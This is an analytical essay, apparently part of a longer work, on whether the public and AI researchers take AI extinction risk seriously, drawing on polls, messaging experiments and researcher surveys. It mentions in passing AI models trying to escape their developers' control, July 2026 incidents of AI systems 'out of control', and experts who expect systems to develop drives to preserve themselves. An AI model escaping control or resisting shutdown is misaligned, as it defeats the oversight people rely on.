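Some people who take extinction by AI very seriously think campaigners should talk about it less. They think most people dismiss warnings that AI might kill everyone, though they don't share Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the risk itself. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, and another works at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They want stricter rules on AI and expect the technology lobby to get its way in Washington unless many voters object.

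If this view is right, the debate is limited mainly by the public's unwillingness to engage. Even if developers said everything they believe and researchers produced better evidence, not many more people would join in.

### Why people might look away

Psychologists who work on terror management theory argue that people defend themselves against reminders of their own death by clinging to what they already believe and playing down the reminder. Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expect the slogan to catch people's attention but then lead most of them to dismiss it. They suggest that people already working on AI safety are unusual in being able to think about mass death and carry on working.

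People also underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. If a system's ability doubled every six months, it would be 1,024 times as great after five years, but someone who assumed it gained the same amount every six months would expect it to be only 11 times as great. Experiments have found this bias even in highly educated people who know about it. The paper argues that it makes scenarios such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. But experts disagree about whether AI's abilities will keep growing like this, so a reader may find the scenario far-fetched for a sound reason rather than because of this bias.

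Films may also make the danger harder to take seriously. *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help people imagine losing control of machines, but they do it with heroes and killer robots. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the concern that audiences then dismiss the whole subject as fantasy. It quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote in 2013 that after so many "'end of the world' Hollywood productions" it may be hard to persuade the public that real catastrophes could happen.

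Finally, people engage more with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. A campaigner's post called *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds that stories need someone to rescue if they are to move people to act, and that if everyone dies, there is no survivor to root for and "no role to play".

The paper admits that it has no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI. Its own examples suggest that fear of death is a weak explanation. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, except for a small peak when the 2023 extinction statement came out. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news reports that a Belgian man and two American teenagers had killed themselves, and the last jump brought a rise in searches for "AI regulation". Those stories are also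 about death, as is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that the paper credits with changing public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 could connect the film with Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is plausible, but it suggests that people can face a story about mass death when it feels real to them, and that personal relevance matters much more than fear of death.

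### A contest between eighteen messages

The paper's best evidence is a test of which messages would make people take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered fifteen questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. A message scores zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often, and below zero if they pick it as least compelling more often. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly, which was a problem with the impact scores in the Zurich headline experiments.

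Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall. The abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics", which is slightly too strong, because people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth out of six.

The test shows which messages people preferred, so one theme had to finish last. It can't show that extinction messages have no effect, because nobody compared them with sending no message. Nor did anyone check whether participants later signed a petition. The focus groups also raise a doubt about the winning theme, because people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The test took place nine months before the July 2026 break-ins, so a campaigner relying on it now would be assuming that neither those events nor Coxon's resignation changed how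 people respond to the messages.

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to begin with jobs, children and relationships, then direct people's concern towards laws that would also help prevent a catastrophe. For example, a law passed after a teenager's suicide might require companies to test chatbots before release, and the inspectors who enforce it could later check whether a model tries to escape its developers' control. They compare this to environmental politics, where separate campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one cause. They concede that a campaign might stop after winning only an age limit on chatbots.

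The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, gives different advice. Its *How to discuss AI Risks* tells people to start with shared values and to "speak plainly and personally", but the conversation is still about catastrophe.

Campaigners who follow the paper's advice will say less about extinction than they believe, which is what Coxon accused executives of doing. The campaigners may have a better motive, but voters could still feel misled if they later learned that a campaign about chatbots and children was also meant to prevent human extinction.

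### Most Americans say AI could destroy humanity

Most US adults polled after Coxon's resignation saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, which counts against the view that the public will not engage with extinction warnings. Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, less than a week after he posted. Of these, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). About half thought that AI leaders who warned of this risk believed their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

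Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". This is easy to agree with, since someone who puts the danger at 1% may well be concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September) also found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

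Many Americans already feared that AI would cause human extinction before September 2026. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% gave one of the two most worried answers. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI, and 41% were concerned that one would cause human extinction. The questions differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

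YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides a better comparison. Between 2023 and September 2026, this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The Politico poll found a smaller political gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

Campaigners disagree about whether public worry about loss of control fell before the warning. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as steady at around 60% in various polls, but *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation finding that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, so the two-year fall presumably comes from comparing that survey with an older one. If the two surveys worded the question differently,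 some of the fall may not be real.

The public is more worried about AI than many specialists are. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published a comparison in April 2025. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. About half the public felt more concerned than excited about AI, as did 15% of the experts. The questions covered AI in general, so they don't show what either group thought about extinction.

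*Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a German survey that included scenarios in which machines destroy humanity. Researchers at RWTH Aachen University asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts to rate a selection of 71 possible developments over the next decade. The public was deeply concerned about existential threats, while the experts thought such outcomes highly unlikely. Expected benefits influenced the experts' overall judgment of a development about three times as strongly as risks did, whereas the public gave risks much more weight. The survey dates from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and either group may have changed its mind since.

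The German results suggest that the public is more worried about extinction than people who study AI for a living. If the public were avoiding the thought, we would expect them to be less worried.

### Agreeing, ranking and acting

Agreeing in a survey that AI could destroy humanity takes a few seconds and commits the respondent to nothing. Some of the 17% who told Public First that it was almost certain probably did not mean it literally. If they all did, about one in six American adults would be working and saving for retirement while expecting humanity to end.

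AI ranks low when pollsters ask people to compare it with other concerns. When the Seismic Foundation asked people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland about important problems in June 2025, respondents put war, climate change, mental health and unemployment ahead of the use of AI. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023, partly to follow up YouGov's question about the end of the human race, and estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI. Its respondents also ranked AI below the four other specific threats to humanity that it listed. Yet in the same month, nearly half of Americans said they were concerned about extinction by AI. These findings are compatible if most people think about the danger only when a pollster brings it up.

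AI has climbed some rankings since. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that Americans in Chapman University's October 2026 survey of fears were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or cyberterrorism. But voters' top three issues that month were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that inflation had ranked first for four years.

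Policy questions are more useful to a politician, but the answers depend on the choices offered. In the Politico poll, which asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose to slow development, while only 30% chose to stop it until the systems' safety could be evaluated. A campaigner could cite the first poll to claim that nearly half the country wants a pause, and an AI company could cite the second to reply that most people don't.

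Milder measures have wide support. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll from October in which 64% of Americans said development was too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main worry was losing his job to "a train of self-driving trucks" on the interstate. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that in August 2026, before Coxon resigned, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

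Americans have acted against AI data centres in their towns, but far fewer people have acted on a fear of extinction. Lichtenberg cites a Data Center Watch count of at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. The post about extinction as a first sentence contrasts town halls on data centres that had to move outdoors to fit everyone in with the small turnout at the world's largest AI safety protest.

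The paper's claim is therefore wrong if it means that people can't think about extinction, but closer to right if it means that few will give up an evening for it. But people may stay at home for other reasons. Opponents of a new building can ask the town council to refuse a permit, whereas someone frightened of superintelligence has no obvious meeting to attend. If people had a specific legislative vote to support or oppose, the number who phoned their representatives would be better evidence of whether fear of extinction moves people to act.

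### What happened to people who came to listen

A few studies have tested whether a longer argument changes people's minds. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke about his book at Harvard University for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) analysed the responses of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees, those whose two surveys they could match.

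The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer was 40–60% before the talk and 60–80% afterwards. The mean rose by less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people (54) stayed in the same range, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates the most.

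| Prior knowledge of the argument | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People also became more confident in their estimates.

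The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and was already unusually worried. By comparison, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Someone who finds the subject morbid or silly would probably have stayed at home, and the theory that people avoid thinking about death mostly concerns such people. The result for newcomers, which matters most to campaigners, is based on fifteen people, and the apparent drop among experts is based on two.

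About half the audience is missing from the results, and people who disliked the talk may have been less likely to fill in the second survey. Those who did may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even anonymously. Soares was assessing the effect of his own talk, although he and Kestin report most of these weaknesses. The second survey took place straight after the event, so it can't show whether anyone still thought the same a month later.

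At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell slightly, from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules because they had gained votes, though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

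A three-point swing may hide much more movement. In an audience of 1,000, it could mean that 30 people changed sides, or that 230 went one way and 200 the other. A yes-or-no vote also misses people who changed their estimate without changing sides. Someone who arrived thinking the risk was 40% and left thinking it was 5% might have voted yes both times. Like those at Harvard, people who pay to watch a debate about extinction have chosen to engage with it.

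The two events still hint that format affects how opinion moves. At Harvard, one person made the case for danger and a moderator raised objections, and opinion moved towards danger. In Toronto, two opponents had equal time, and opinion moved slightly away from it. With one event of each kind, the difference could easily be chance, but it is a reason to be careful about claiming that people become more worried once they hear the arguments, since the effect may depend on who else is speaking.

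In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson, an advocate of public campaigning, showed 100 people material about catastrophic risk for an average of three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and 21% said they were "much more" concerned. But asking people whether something has just changed their mind invites them to say yes. The Zurich experiments avoided this problem by using a control group, and found only a small increase in concern.

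A better test would not let people choose the subject. Researchers could recruit a random sample and pay everyone to attend a lecture, with half hearing about AI risk and half about something else. Three months later, they could ask both groups what they believed about AI risk and whether they had written to anyone about it.

### Why Coxon's post spread

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. On 10 September, Lichtenberg reported that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views. Later that day, Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, put the figure at 150 million, citing Bloomberg. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg reported in September 2026 that it had drawn 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that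 "the world is in peril", and his post drew about 1 million views in its first 48 hours.

These figures count views, not people. One person who sees a post several times can add several views, and many others scroll past without reading it. Lichtenberg overlooks this when he describes more than 100 million accounts as having spoken. Even so, the gap between Coxon and the other two is far too large for the counting method to explain.

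The change could be described as a shift in the Overton window, an idea that Joseph Overton, an analyst at a libertarian think tank in Michigan, developed in the 1990s. The window is the range of positions on an issue that politicians can safely hold at a given time, and it shifts as people repeat ideas that once sounded fringe. Lichtenberg thinks extinction by AI was mostly outside the window until September 2026. That seems a fair description of the Senate, but it does not explain much, because the main evidence that the window moved is that politicians began saying things they had not said before.

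Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade at least offers a mechanism, because people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. A related process, an information cascade, can mislead even people who reason carefully. Suppose everyone has a private hunch about whether AI is dangerous, and each hunch is right two times in three:

1. The first two people each say that AI is dangerous, following their own hunches.
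2. The third person's hunch is that AI is safe. But two hunches now point to danger and one to safety, which makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of danger, so the third person also says it is dangerous.
3. The fourth person knows that the third would have said this either way, and so learns nothing new from it. The fourth is in the same position as the third and makes the same choice, as does everyone after that.

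A hundred people may then agree in public because of two hunches. If both hunches are wrong, which happens one time in nine, all hundred people will be wrong too.

Researchers have found that cascades often start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts happened to share a post first. That could explain why Coxon's post spread widely and Sharma's did not. It is a weaker explanation for the replies from Hubinger and Marks, who work on the technology and had their own evidence.

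Growing hostility to data centres is a rival explanation. People who already resented AI companies may have been glad to share a post in which an insider accused those companies of gambling with people's lives. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, there was no public backlash against AI to help spread his warning. Pollsters found that American opinion on data centres shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed a local data centre.

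The timing fits Leike and Hinton better than Sharma, whose post appeared just as opinion was turning. If the backlash explains the difference, it must have taken several more months to build. YouGov's figures also fit this theory poorly, because worry about extinction has grown only among liberals, while opposition to data centres crosses party lines. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both moved to restrict data centres in the summer of 2026. A general dislike of AI companies could have made people share Sharma's post without making them more afraid.

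Lichtenberg notes that the backlash and a cascade could have worked together, since an already angry audience makes a cascade easier to start. He gives less weight to the differences between the messages. He calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line he quotes from Leike is about a company's priorities, while Coxon warned of extinction. A senior colleague also backed Coxon within hours, and the July break-ins had given readers a recent example of AI systems out of control. I expect these factors mattered at least as much as power bills, though nobody has measured the effect of either.

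None of these explanations depends on whether Coxon was right. Only a hundredth as many people saw Sharma's warning, but that does not make it less likely to be true. Public opinion of AI may not have changed much. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. At the end of September, after all those views, the figure was 53%.

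### The response in Washington

Politicians from both parties reacted quickly. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Earlier resignations had not produced a similar response. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until the government had mandatory safeguards and a thorough testing system.

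These statements differ greatly in what they would require. Calling a risk scary does not commit a senator to any law, while supporting a pause means supporting a halt to work at some of the most valuable companies in the country. The early agreement between the parties may end when they have to vote on a specific bill.

The executive branch was much less receptive. Constantin reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The phrase usually means a spiral in which bad news feeds on itself, so the official may have meant something like a cascade. But a cascade would explain only how the fear spread, not whether it was unfounded. President Trump also dismissed the talk of extinction and opposed slowing development because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

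In the Associated Press-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of Americans thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI. Far more thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party would handle it better than the other, so a politician who takes up the extinction warning can't yet count on it to win votes.

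## What AI researchers say when they are surveyed

Most of the warnings in the news in September 2026 came from current or former employees of a few companies. Headlines often call such people AI researchers, as in *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms* (Hsiao, 2026), a report on the July letter. The field is much larger. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) counted 165,226 people who wrote AI papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The letter's first-day signatories would be less than 1% of that number.

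The results of the two largest surveys of published AI researchers seem to conflict on whether the field is alarmed about catastrophic risks. In one, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. In the other, the typical researcher gave extinction or a similarly bad outcome a 5% chance, and more than a third gave it at least 10%.

### What worries researchers most

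O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 randomly selected authors from this group in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. The respondents included social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it as a tool, as well as people who build it. Just over three-quarters worked at universities or research organisations.

One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes spending a summer reading the answers and sorting them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three for an answer that raised several worries. The table gives the four largest categories and some others relevant to this debate.

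| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified fears) | 1.6% |
| Environment | 1.3% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% shows that few researchers put extinction first, and the UCL team presents it as a corrective to talk of extinction. But no worry came close to dominating. Bias, which critics of the focus on extinction often want people to discuss instead, got 4.5%, and that doesn't show that AI researchers don't care about bias.

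The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. People who wrote about control, advanced AI, safety or disempowerment may have had much the same danger in mind as those who mentioned extinction. Adding those four categories to existential risk gives 4.0 + 2.0 + 1.6 + 1.0 + 3.4 = 12.0%, which would still leave about seven in eight researchers naming something else. The real share is probably lower than 12%, because the sum counts an answer twice if it belongs to two of these categories, and some answers had little to do with catastrophe. For example, one person in the "advanced AI" category wrote only that AGI was "the most interesting one".

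The sum includes fears about AI systems themselves but not about what people might do with them. A researcher worried about terrorists using AI to design a virus would fall under malicious use, but might expect as many deaths as anyone in the existential category. The team's published example of malicious use, however, came from a respondent who was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" and feared what people would do with much stupider systems.

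The survey of researchers reused questions from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics so that their answers could be compared with the public's. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. Another 9% of researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

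Researchers and the public agreed much more about harms than about benefits. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. After that, the public worried about worse customer service, and researchers worried about people spending less time with each other. So the two groups seem to differ mainly in how much good they expect, and Pew's American survey also found experts much more hopeful than the public. The UCL comparison is rough because its researchers came from 92 countries and its public from only one, but the researchers based in Britain answered much like the rest.

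### What probability they give to extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey that asked AI researchers for numerical estimates. In October 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Katja Grace runs the survey for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley.

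The survey team told everyone to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then estimated the probability of five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", with the five estimates adding up to 100%. Later in the survey, each person got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

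| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same result | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same result "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

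The means were higher than the medians, at 9% for an extremely bad outcome and 16.2% for the general question about extinction. A minority of very high answers can raise a mean substantially, so the median is a better guide to the typical researcher's view.

The median probability given for extinction through loss of control of AI was 10%, twice the median for extinction by AI from any cause. A consistent group would not answer this way, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But the two questions went to different random groups, whose opinions differed only slightly. Many people answer in round numbers, and the middle respondent was close to the border between 5% and 10%. The median was 10% in the group asked about loss of control, where 51% answered 10% or more, and 5% in the other group, where 47% did.

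Other surveys of researchers have found similarly mixed views. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2019 in which 524 researchers gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In another, from 2022, 36% of 327 language-technology researchers thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

### How one person can give both answers

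A researcher might be almost sure that AI-made falsehoods will damage elections in the next few years, and also think there is a 5% chance that AI will one day cause human extinction. She may well name misinformation when asked in one survey what worries her most, and give 5% when asked in another for the probability of extinction. Both answers are accurate, but a question that allows one answer doesn't show what else worries someone, and a question about probability doesn't show how often they think about the subject.

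Grace and colleagues' results suggest that many researchers do think this way. They also asked 1,345 people how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh in the team's ordering, behind inequality and biased systems. In both surveys, misinformation is among researchers' biggest worries, and extinction isn't at the top.

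In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Of those asked, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. A newspaper could accurately report either that most researchers are hopeful about AI and think outsiders misunderstand it, or that most see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

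O'Donovan and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Of their respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, though each respondent decided what AGI meant. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and much less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%). They were also more in favour of developing AI as quickly as possible, so expecting AGI does not reliably make a researcher cautious.

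Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is higher than the typical published researcher's, but between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. However, his estimate was for the next ten years, while the shortest period in the AI Impacts questions was a century. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is far higher than most researchers' estimates.

### Each team's criticism of the other

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such forecasts at all. In their view, the AI Impacts questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hide the doubt and diversity that are normal in science. They also point out that the group behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

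In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace agrees with critics of the survey that researchers' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable. But she argues that the guesses are still informative, because thousands of answers around 5% refute the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That is a good reason to ask the question, but not to put 5% into a cost-benefit calculation. The charge that the survey hides the diversity of opinion seems unfair, since Grace and her colleagues published the spread of answers and emphasized how wide it was.

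Grace thinks the UCL survey has a weaker method than her own AI Impacts survey. She gives its response rate as 4%, against 15% for hers, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. Both UCL figures are correct, because the 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started the survey and the 4% counts only the 4,260 whose answers the team used. The AI Impacts figure counts everyone who answered anything, so it should be compared with the 7.6%. Grace also complains that the UCL team threw out a fifth of the completed surveys and doesn't appear to have tried to measure whether the people who replied were unusual. The team kept only people who had ticked a consent box, which may explain the missing fifth, and it accepts that its respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

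A survey that most invitees ignore can be badly misleading if those who reply have unusual opinions. The Harvard audience that chose to hear Soares speak is an extreme example of self-selection. Kestin and Soares adapted their main question from the AI Impacts survey, and even before the talk the audience's average answer was about three times that of the researchers in that survey.

A reader made the same objection to the AI Impacts survey in a comment under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, which summarizes the results. The reader wrote that researchers who aren't concerned about AI's risks may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and by paying participants $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people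 can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The best check is to look at participants who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They would have had no special reason to take part, and their median estimate was also 5%.

That check makes it very unlikely that worried activists produced the 5% by answering in large numbers. It is less useful against the opposite problem, researchers ignoring the survey because they find the subject silly. AI Impacts invited people who declined its 2024 survey to explain why, but only twelve did. Two of them included objections to this kind of research among their reasons.

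About 1,570 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if all of the roughly 17,000 people who didn't reply thought there was no danger, those 1,570 would still be about 8% of everyone invited. The true share is surely much higher, because it is hard to believe that every non-respondent was certain there was no danger.

### How much the wording matters

The format of a survey question can change the answers far more than any plausible bias in who replies. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which people estimated the odds of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they had to give a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they had to give the odds as "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

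Grace doubts this undermines her own results. She knows of only one case of such a large effect, and she argues that a researcher who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. Confusion about tiny numbers would also not explain why many people said 10% or more. The lightning example may have nudged people towards very small odds, so there is no reason to think the lower figure better reflects what they believe. But if a change of format can move an answer this far, a median of 5% is better read as a sign that respondents consider the outcome unlikely but possible than as a measurement.

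Grace and colleagues found a large wording effect in their own survey. Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but did not give them the same chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116. An occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The extinction questions also covered "severe disempowerment", so it is unclear which outcome respondents had in mind. Grace says that researchers often seem more concerned about outcomes other than extinction. Headlines saying that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction therefore overstate the survey's findings.

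### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates why experts' estimates of existential risk from AI differ so much. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. He reached most of the safety researchers through a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded his work.

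Respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two groups. People with what Field calls the "controllable tool" outlook thought that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People with the "uncontrollable agent" outlook expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The tool group generally wanted AGI sooner.

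Many respondents knew little about the ideas behind the warnings. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the theory that a system with almost any goal will tend to seek certain other things, such as its own survival, because they help it reach the goal. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it.

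Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers. His sample also included safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because of their job. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

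His own experiment counts against the explanation too. He randomly gave respondents one of four short readings, three that warned about powerful technology and one ordinary news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None of the readings changed opinions much. If ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear explanation by a leading AI researcher should have had some visible effect, though a few pages may be too little to make up for years of unfamiliarity. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which also fits the explanation poorly.

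Field did find some common ground. Although 43% of respondents agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

### High hopes and high fears

Bao, Calice and Brossard, in a 2025 study that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, also found many scientists who hold apparently opposite views. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical method to group them by their views of AI's risks and benefits. They did the same for members of the public.

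| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists surveyed expected AI to do a great deal of both harm and good. Journalists looking for an optimist to debate a pessimist would pass over most of them. However, the response rate was only 8%. The study also measured views of AI's social effects in general, so a scientist could be in the ambivalent group without having considered extinction.

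In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no extra precautions. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts usually see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own.

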